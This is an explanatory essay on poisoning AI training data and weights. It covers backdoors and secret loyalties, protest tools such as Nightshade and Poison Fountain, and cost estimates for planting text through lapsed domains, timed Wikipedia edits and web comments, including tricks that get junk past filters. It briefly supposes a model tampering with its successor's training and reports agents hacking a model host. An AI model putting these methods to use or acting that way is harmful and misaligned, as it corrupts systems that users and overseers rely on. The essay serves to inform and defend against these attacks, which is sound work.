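# Mass poisoning of AI models and trust in technology

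## How AI models are made and how ordinary software earns trust

Poisoning an AI model means deliberately corrupting its training data, or the stored numbers that training produces, so that the model misbehaves in ways its users do not expect. Mass poisoning affects very many people or systems, either because the attacker poisons many models or because many people depend on one. How far such an attack could reach and how it would affect confidence in technology depend on who helps make a model and why people trust ordinary software.

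The models at issue are mostly language models, which take in text and calculate how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks and scraps of code. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and calculates again. The calculation uses a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which account for almost everything that distinguishes one model from another. Reflection AI's Beam model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and 501.3 billion weights, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

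An agent is a language model connected to tools. Part of its output is a command, such as to open a web page or edit a file. Surrounding software carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model as new text, repeating this until the task ends. A chatbot's reader may notice a mistake in its output, but an agent can write a mistake straight into a file system.

### From web page to finished model

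Production begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. For Beam, Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Classifiers, which are small programs trained to score text, then sorted these into mathematics, code, science, English and other languages, and separate filters for each group removed the weaker documents. To design the filters, the staff had another AI model grade a random sample of a few thousand documents per group from 0 to 4, then looked for rules that would remove those with low grades.

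Nobody reads such a corpus, because one person spending a second on each of 97 billion documents would need about three thousand years. The first people who can influence a model are therefore the millions who write web pages and publish code, and the checks on what enters the training data are mostly automatic. In Beam's final mixture, English web pages and code each supply about 35% of the tokens, and scientific and technical text supplies another 24%.

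Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this text to set the model's weights, which start as random numbers. At each step the program takes a batch of text, predicts every token from the tokens before it, and computes a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then calculates how a small change in each weight *w* would affect the loss *L*, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers *L*. In the simplest version the rule is *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the size of the move.

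Open-1B, a small model from the company Gensyn, went through 80,957 training steps, most of them on about 4.7 million tokens each (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Each document therefore changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight is the sum of small changes from an enormous number of documents, so no particular place in the file holds a given web page.

After this initial training, developers usually train the model on smaller amounts of more carefully chosen text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stretch of long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it how to respond to users and gives it much of its skill. In Olmo 3, the model first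 imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers now use this last method, reinforcement learning, on a very large scale. Reflection AI ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions workers, hired through data work platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Another contractor, Mercor, recruits specialists in medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Nolan reported no tampering with training material, but this one firm serves several competing developers,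 including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Users and other models also contribute training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists chats from users who allow their use, data from employees' use of internal models, and text generated by AI systems, including systems Anthropic never released. The developer's staff choose the sources, set the filters, write the rewards and hold the weights.

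### Release, and the people who modify copies

A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access. Users then send text and get text back, and only the company can change the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the open-weight model, run it without supervision and alter it.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, describes the website Hugging Face as their primary destination. Many of the files there are modified copies. People fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely, and then upload the result. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. Some modifications remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Searching the site for "abliterated", the usual word for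 these copies, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Model documentation is poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical descriptive field missing or wrong. Somebody who downloads a modified copy relies on the original developer, everyone who has changed it since, and the host's security, often without a reliable record of who those people were. Hosts can be breached too. CBS News mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers.

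### What trust in software rests on

Trust can mean an attitude or justified reliance. The attitude is a readiness to run a program without checking what it does. Reliance is justified when there is good evidence that the program will do what people count on it to do. Users' attitude may not match the evidence. They may be comfortable with a program full of hidden faults, or avoid a sound one because of a rumour.

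Hardly anyone who installs a web browser has read its code. They can still be justified in relying on it, because other people can check the code, some do, and news spreads when they find a problem. This justification depends on whether checking is possible and whether anyone has a reason to do it.

People can check what ordinary software does in several ways. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. A reviewer can read the source and find the line that opens a network connection or deletes a file. Without the source, specialists can still take the compiled program apart and work out what it does. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stresses this fallback. Testers can also run the program on chosen inputs, compare the results with what they expected, and see which lines their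 tests never reached.

Readers and testers need to know that they have the same file as the users, and they can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A public formula turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and a good formula makes it impractical to construct two files with the same fingerprint. Hashes also have simpler uses. Reflection AI found duplicate web documents by comparing hashes of their text, using an older formula that is adequate for that task.

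A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public, and computes the signature from the secret key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches this exact file and was made with the secret key. This doesn't prove that the file is safe, because a dishonest publisher, or a thief who steals the key, can sign a malicious program.

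One gap remains, between the source that reviewers read and the compiled program that users run, since somebody could slip something in during translation. Reproducible builds close most of it. Several parties compile the same source independently, and if their files have the same hash, no single build machine added anything. (A corrupted compiler that all of them share could still defeat the check, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984.)

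Ordinary software also earns trust through its maintainers' track records and through outside researchers and auditors who look for faults. Public catalogues list the faults they find. Once someone locates a fault, a programmer can fix the code and send out a patch, and users can roll back to the previous version while they wait.

### Which of these supports a model lacks

Hashes and signatures work on a file of weights as they do on any other file. They can show that a download matches what the developer published, but not what training put into the weights.

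Models differ most from ordinary software in how hard they are to read. Anyone can open Beam's weights and print all 501 billion numbers, but no number or group of numbers corresponds to an instruction the way a line of source code does. The model's behaviour comes from billions of multiplications together. Semgrep, which sells code-security tools and has no reason to play down the problem, says analysts can in principle reach a total description of a compiled program but have "nowhere close to this capability" with models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network compute, can explain pieces of a model, but nobody has yet derived from the weights alone a full account of how a large model will behave.

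If the weights are unreadable, the training data and recipe are the nearest thing to source code, but developers seldom publish them. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 models and model groups against 24 requirements on pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19, and none gave access to its training code or enough information to replicate its data. Documentation can also become vaguer with successive releases. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports give only broader descriptions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies across a wider range of topics, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and the companies were most opaque about training data and computing.

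European law now requires a public summary of a model's training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The summaries are coarse. Anthropic's lists Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face as sources, describes its private datasets as "covering diverse domains and content types", and includes .com, .org and .net addresses among the crawled sites. An outsider could not tell from it whether a particular page was used to train the model. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found 80 summaries and lists 46 models without one.

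A few groups publish everything. Olmo 3 comes with its data, code and intermediate versions, and so does the Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). But Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, so most people want to use models that outsiders can't examine as fully.

Even when a developer publishes everything, other people usually cannot rebuild the identical model, as they could with a reproducible software build. Computers store most numbers in these calculations to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands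 of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. According to Donaghy and colleagues, this is why someone who follows a published recipe faithfully still ends up with slightly different weights. The hashes then fail to match, and nobody can tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was honest rounding or tampering.

*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in a model's starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Such differences can matter for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in experiments on models of up to a billion weights, a prompt that got past one model's refusals might fail on another pretrained separately with the same data recipe.

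This obstacle can be overcome, but doing so is expensive. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end, meaning that the same machines give the same result twice. This helps the developer more than it helps an outsider with different hardware. Gensyn went further with Open-1B. It made every kind of chip compute each sum in the same fixed order, published the data and a saved copy of the model for every hundred steps, and released a tool that lets anyone replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes.

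Training this way was about five times slower than normal, and Gensyn could train Open-1B on only a tenth of the data used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a standard set of tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. A successful replay of the whole run would prove that the declared data produced the model. It would not show whether anyone had planted something in that data, but people could search the data for it.

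Testing is still possible with AI models, but it provides weaker assurance. Testers cannot see which parts of a model their questions left unexercised, whereas with ordinary software they can see which lines of code their tests missed. Test results vary too, because rounding also affects a finished model when it answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that identical weights and prompts can give different outputs on different chips, which makes it hard to tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a measurement in which the choice of hardware and batch size changed the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points.

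Repair is slower and less certain. The operator of an online service can switch back to an earlier model quickly, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Switching back also helps only if somebody knows which earlier version was clean, and several versions may be poisoned because successive versions often share much of their training data. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so a developer can either train it further and hope to change one behaviour without disturbing others, or start again. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, which is small by current standards, Ettinger and colleagues put the whole training process at about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at market rates.

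Trust in a model therefore depends much more on reputation. In July 2026 Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. A clean record like that would be fairly strong evidence of safety for a program whose source code many people read, but it is weaker evidence for a model. Nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, so the record would look just as clean if a model had a well-hidden one.

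## What counts as poisoning and what makes it mass poisoning

Writers on AI security use the word "poisoning" for problems that need different remedies. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) defines it as the deliberate manipulation of training data, but its summary also covers tampering with sources that a finished system only looks up. The narrower meaning is more useful because deleting a web page usually stops a chatbot from repeating a lie it looked up there, while a lie learned in training stays in the model's weights after the page is gone.

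Even in the narrower sense, deliberately changing a model's training data or weights counts as poisoning only if it is done secretly or without permission. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on American national security, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call such changes "secret or unauthorized." This covers both an intruder who tampers with a model without permission and a chief executive who does so secretly but may have full authority to change it.

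### Who can change what

An attacker can poison a model by adding corrupted material to its training data or by altering its weights directly. Crude damage to the weights is fairly easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the loss for each, so random damage appears as a sudden jump in the loss. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the genuine file. A developer can catch the swap by comparing hashes, unless the attacker can also change the recorded hash.

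Outsiders can put text where developers collect pretraining data, but they cannot be sure it will get through the filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe an apparent success in 2025, when a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get past the model's refusals. Their account relies on a report that Pliny co-wrote, and it is hard to reconcile with Semgrep's later statement that it knew of no such case in a widely used open model.

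Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, such as an engineer or a contractor's employee. User ratings are an exception, since a group of users could get a chatbot to produce bad answers and give them a thumbs-up. Developers also use AI models to help build later ones, and a model with aims of its own could tamper with its successor's training.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and largely dismiss criminals, who earn more from ransomware and theft. Hershkovitz includes criminals and business rivals. His broader list seems safer, because companies already publish flattering pages for chatbots to find, and training crawlers may collect the same pages at no extra cost to the companies.

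### What the attacker wants

The simplest aim is general degradation, which makes a model worse at most things or at a whole field such as programming. Developers test their models' abilities constantly, so they are likely to notice a large drop.

A model with a planted belief repeats a false claim or favours one side whenever a certain subject comes up. Banerjee and Aarne call systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can find it by asking about politics many times. A false claim about an obscure medicine or a small company could go undetected, because evaluators may not think to ask about it.

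Such questioning reveals a backdoor only if a tester happens to include the trigger. The trigger can be a fixed word, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it can also be a concept, since language models respond to meaning. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except one government's contractors.

The attacker usually decides in advance what a backdoored model will do, but a secret loyalty leaves more of that to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as covertly advancing the interests of a specific person or organisation while appearing to operate normally. It ranks backdoors, narrow loyalties and full loyalties by how open-ended the hidden behaviour is. Banerjee and Aarne add that the same method of poisoning might produce a simple bias in a weak model and deliberate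 scheming in a stronger one. They judge that the models of the time lacked the abilities a full loyalty needs, but might soon acquire them.

Official terminology classifies poisoning partly by these aims and partly by what the attacker alters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning side by side. The first three terms describe what the attacker wants ("availability" means general degradation), while "model" describes what the attacker alters. Editing a model's weights to install a backdoor therefore counts as both backdoor and model poisoning.

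### What is not poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without that text is unaffected. The OECD's summary of the NIST classification lists prompt injection separately.

Many chatbots also search the web before answering and add what they find to the user's question. A false page can then shape the answer even if the model was never trained on it. The same page becomes poison if a crawler later collects it and a developer trains a model on it. This is one reason Hershkovitz worries about the Pravda network, a Russian-linked influence operation.

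Honest mistakes do not count as poisoning either. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, an extract from an essay in The Conversation, lists jokes on Reddit as a way to poison data. Including jokes meant only to amuse other readers makes the term too broad, because nearly everyone who has posted online would then be a poisoner. A joke and a planted lie may have the same effect on a model, but people who make honest errors do not change tactics when a developer improves its filters.

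Restrictions that a developer announces are not poisoning. A model that openly refuses to help with weapons may annoy some users, but they know about the restriction and can choose another model.

### Three meanings of "mass"

"Mass poisoning" could mean that an attacker planted many documents, that an attacker poisoned many models, or that many people and systems rely on one poisoned model. The third can happen without the other two. For example, an insider could replace the weights of a popular chatbot with a poisoned version just before release. Everyone who uses the chatbot would then depend on a poisoned model, even though the insider planted no documents and corrupted only one model.

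Conversely, a million corrupted pages harm nobody if filters discard them, and a thousand poisoned models on Hugging Face do little damage if nobody downloads them.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this kind of dependence with an invented scenario set in 2028, when a handful of coding agents write most new American code. Chinese intelligence officers poison one agent so that it adds subtle faults when it recognises American software. Banks, military contractors and government agencies deploy its code for nine months before the developer finds out, and by then nobody can tell which programs updated in that time are safe. Many of the victims would never have used the agent themselves but would have had an account at a bank whose programmers did.

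Reach is harder to measure when a backdoor is narrow. A backdoor that activates only in one company's code harms only that company, even if a billion people use the model. But until someone identifies the trigger, every other user has reason to wonder whether they are affected, so far more people can lose confidence in the model than the backdoor harms.

### The invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying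 that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this account in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). That title is almost certainly wrong about training data, because developers take weeks or months to train and test a model, and several models could hardly have been trained on the page overnight. A rival's failed attempt also suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the champion, but it did not work. He thinks the main reason was that several other pages, including his own BBC article exposing the hoax, had raised his standing in search results. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best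 Anything* likewise calls the stunt a modern search-ranking trick, on a subject that nobody looks up.

Germain had therefore deceived the chatbots without poisoning them. The method is still a serious problem. He cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's blog post that ranked the company first around 44% of the time, and he found similar manipulation on health and personal finance topics. But the operators can respond by changing how their systems choose sources, without retraining the models.

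### Poisoning as protest

Nightshade, a program that University of Chicago researchers made for artists, alters training if a developer uses the images it has treated. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) examined a data set of 600 million pictures and found that over 92% of concepts were each associated with less than 0.04% of them. To corrupt one concept, an attacker has to outweigh only the small share of pictures associated with it.

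The program starts with a photograph *x* of a dog, captioned "dog", and a picture *a* of a cat. It searches for a small change δ to the photograph that minimises *D*(*F*(*x* + δ), *F*(*a*)), where *F* turns a picture into the list of numbers an image model uses to represent it, and *D* is the distance between two such lists. A limit on δ keeps the change too slight for people to notice, so they still see a correctly captioned dog. But a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats.

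Shan and colleagues tested this by updating Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, on 100,000 clean images plus the poisoned ones. The model got the target concept wrong about 85% of the time with 100 poisoned images and about 96% with 200. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. That took 25,000 poisoned images, far more than the 100 or 200 used to corrupt one concept.

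The researchers trained those models themselves. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but this does not show that any commercial generator has learned from images altered with it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a countermeasure called LightShed, a program that learns to reconstruct the added pattern and subtracts it from the picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can also remove such protection. Nightshade's makers warned at its release that it was unlikely to stay effective for long, according to MediaNama (2024).

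Nightshade's makers said their goal was to make unlicensed data more expensive to use, rather than to break models. Artists can ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary and artists can't reliably check it. Ben Zhao, one of the makers, told a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade would "give a little bit of teeth to copyright". Artists get what they asked for if developers detect the treated pictures and leave them out, but they gain little if developers clean the pictures and train on them anyway.

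Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an attack on the technology itself. Futurism reported that it asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty computer code. Its anonymous organisers, who reportedly work for large American AI companies, agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They consider regulation inadequate because the technology has already spread around the world, and one of them said that "what's left is weapons".

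It is not known whether any model has trained on this code. Developers may filter it out after a crawler collects it, so for now Poison Fountain is attempted poisoning. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that the project's organisers drew on research in which small amounts of poison were enough. But the Anthropic experiment that 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* mentions in this connection planted a backdoor, while the organisers want to degrade models' overall performance. The Nightshade results suggest that this could take much more poison.

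Other website owners object to crawlers for the more practical reason that they overload servers. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program that feeds crawlers nonsense and is meant to make scraping no longer worth the money.

Critics object that poisoning harms bystanders. 24sata argues that filling the web with poisoned data would hurt everyone who relies on search, summaries and automation. The main concern in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* is hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often use narrower data sets with fewer security checks than those of the large companies the protesters dislike.

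This objection is stronger against Poison Fountain. Its organisers can hurt the industry only by making models worse for the people who use them, and faulty code can end up in programs whose users never chose to rely on AI. They could reply that the danger to humanity outweighs this harm, but that argument depends on the danger being real and on the poison slowing AI down. Someone who asks a model poisoned by Nightshade for a dog and gets a cat has lost much less, and the developer could have avoided the problem by respecting the artist's wishes. Even so, Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to change a model for all its users. In their tests, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, an artist the attack had not targeted.

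The essay in The Conversation suggests that poisoning can be civil disobedience. It cites Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The salted sugar is the closer comparison, because the guests taste the salt and the trick works only while hidden. The law is unsettled. The essay says that American or British computer-misuse laws may apply, and Breen, in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*, reports that some people liken Nightshade to illegal hacking. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

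### A developer that slants its own model

Suppose a developer trains its assistant to favour its owner's companies whenever users ask for advice, and tells nobody. This is poisoning even though the developer followed its own training plan, because it has deliberately and secretly given the weights a behaviour that users do not expect. Hashes and signatures would not reveal it, and internal checks might also fail. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a risk because they can often override security controls and influence the reviews that might expose them.

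A company could produce the same slant by adding hidden instructions to every conversation. That would deceive users just as much, but it would not change the model's weights, and the company could undo it by deleting the instructions.

It is harder to decide how much concealment makes a training choice poisonous. Developers make many such choices, and "poisoning" would lose its meaning if it covered them all. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what a neutral model would be, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations. A workable test is whether the slant depends on users not knowing about it. A developer could announce that its model avoids giving legal advice and lose little, but if it announced that the model steers investors towards its owner's shares, most investors would stop taking the advice.

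## How planted text reaches training data and what keeps it out

For years, researchers studied what poisoned data does to a model and assumed that an attacker could add it to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could get poisoned data into published datasets.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

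Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing and sharing the pictures themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Users download the pictures from the original sites and get whatever is at each address that day. Site owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve different pictures from the old addresses.

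In each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, someone could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images by registering expired domain names for less than $60 a year. Two of the datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, list hundreds of millions of images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domains had already expired. The researchers also tested an attack on a much smaller share. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image classifier on the result. The attack made the classifier mislabel the target image 60% of the time.

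The researchers also bought six lapsed domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded it. Their server returned only an error message, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Planted text could also reach training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which preserve whatever each article contained when it was copied. The program that made the snapshots copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues compared those predictions with 18 months of records on how long bad edits last. They estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to English articles would end up in the snapshot. For the other languages they studied,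 the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offenders to keep a real attacker's success rate well below these estimates.

A hash check can protect a dataset from attackers who buy lapsed domains and replace the pictures hosted there. The publisher lists a hash of every picture along with its address, and the download program discards any file that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, but such changes are often harmless, because site owners routinely resize or re-encode pictures. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned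 picture that passes it.

Six datasets adopted the strict hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three large datasets published after the warning still came without hashes. Hashes also help only if the download script checks them, and most of the popular scripts for downloading two older collections of faces ignored the hashes provided.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order over a full day, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a single badly timed or lucky edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. That would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

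The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick and found none. In the dataset they could check most closely, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and there are no editors to correct it.

### The odds for a planted comment

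General crawls also supply most training text. Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, while Wikipedia provides 0.067%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies an attacker who owns no websites, doesn't know which pages a developer will use, and only leaves comments on other people's pages.

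They split the chance that such a comment enters a corpus into three stages. The page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when a program reduces the page to plain text, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. Each stage's probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so the overall chance is the product of the three.

For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words, then ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

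The last stage consisted of Dolma 3's own filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these gives about 5.5%. The whole calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who picked pages at random, with a 0.13% chance of success on each, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus (250 ÷ 0.0013).

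The attack would take less work than you would expect from that number, because about 97% of those pages have no comment section and the attacker can skip them. The attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), which a spammer with ordinary automation could manage.

The estimate also makes the attack look too easy in other ways. The researchers simulated the injection, so no moderator or spam filter could delete the comments. In Graf and colleagues' platform counts, only about 84,000 of 373,000 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. All the sampled pages came from Common Crawl, so the calculation also assumes that the crawler will return after the comment appears. If moderation and missed visits together kept out nine comments in ten, the attacker would need to post about 63,000 instead of 6,300. That is still feasible, but website operators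 would notice a campaign of that size much more easily.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison is a little misleading, because someone would have to try to plant text on every page in the crawl to reach that share, and each success would add a few dozen words, whereas Wikipedia contributes whole articles.

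In a simulated attack, the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

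Advertising networks also let strangers put content on other people's pages, but planted advertisements failed entirely to reach training data. A script usually loads the advertisement after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some crawlers do, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames whose text the extractor could not reach, and none of the text that did come through was written by an advertiser.

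Planted text has also been found outside the laboratory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for the output of tools that protesters use against crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, the campaign that supplies faulty code, and nearly all the others from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. One Nepenthes page from early 2025 had reached FineWeb, a filtered dataset released for pretraining.

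All of these documents came from sites run by the tools' makers. Zhang and colleagues identified one independent website serving Poison Fountain's output, and Common Crawl had no record of it. They therefore found no sign that the website owners Poison Fountain recruits had put anything into the archive. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they collect.

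### What ordinary filters remove

Developers built most of their filters to make models better, but the filters also protect substantially against poison because they discard nearly all the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the full pipeline behind one well-known dataset, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1% of the original text. An attacker who scatters poison at random will lose most of it to filtering.

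But the filters measure whether text looks like good writing or working code, and poison can look like both. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 164 code samples from Poison Fountain, and 66.5% contained errors such as reversed logic or calls to functions that don't exist. They then ran the campaign's code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a family of coding models. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's makers took code from repositories, so this shows what would happen if somebody uploaded the faulty code there. Only 16.4% of the nonsense from a crawler trap initially got through a text pipeline, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%.

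Developers may also have less reason to filter strictly in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining surprisingly resilient to loosely filtered text. A developer who concludes that junk is harmless and relaxes the filters to get more data would also let in more poisoned text.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference against repeated messages in Graf and colleagues' test. Their filter compared whole documents, but the same comment under a thousand different articles produces a thousand different documents. A filter that compared paragraphs would catch exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model phrase every comment differently.

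Developers can also prefer sources they know. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anybody can post, comparing successive crawls of a page to spot new comments, or removing comment sections before training. Removing comments would stop this particular attack and lose little useful text from article pages, since the article itself stays in the corpus. It would lose more from forums, where the comments are the useful part.

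A familiar source can still be compromised. Both attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe used sources that dataset makers had deliberately chosen. Tamper-proof records of training data would help show when a page changed, but not whether the original was honest. Carlini and colleagues also consider accepting a caption for a picture only if many separate sites agree on it. This would force an attacker to corrupt many sites, but would also discard anything that only one site published, including much specialist knowledge.

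### Why a filter has to catch almost everything

A filter's recall is the share of bad documents it catches. For most purposes, 90% would be very good. If spam is a problem because it wastes computing time, catching 90% of it prevents about 90% of the waste. But if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter's success depends on the number of bad documents that remain.

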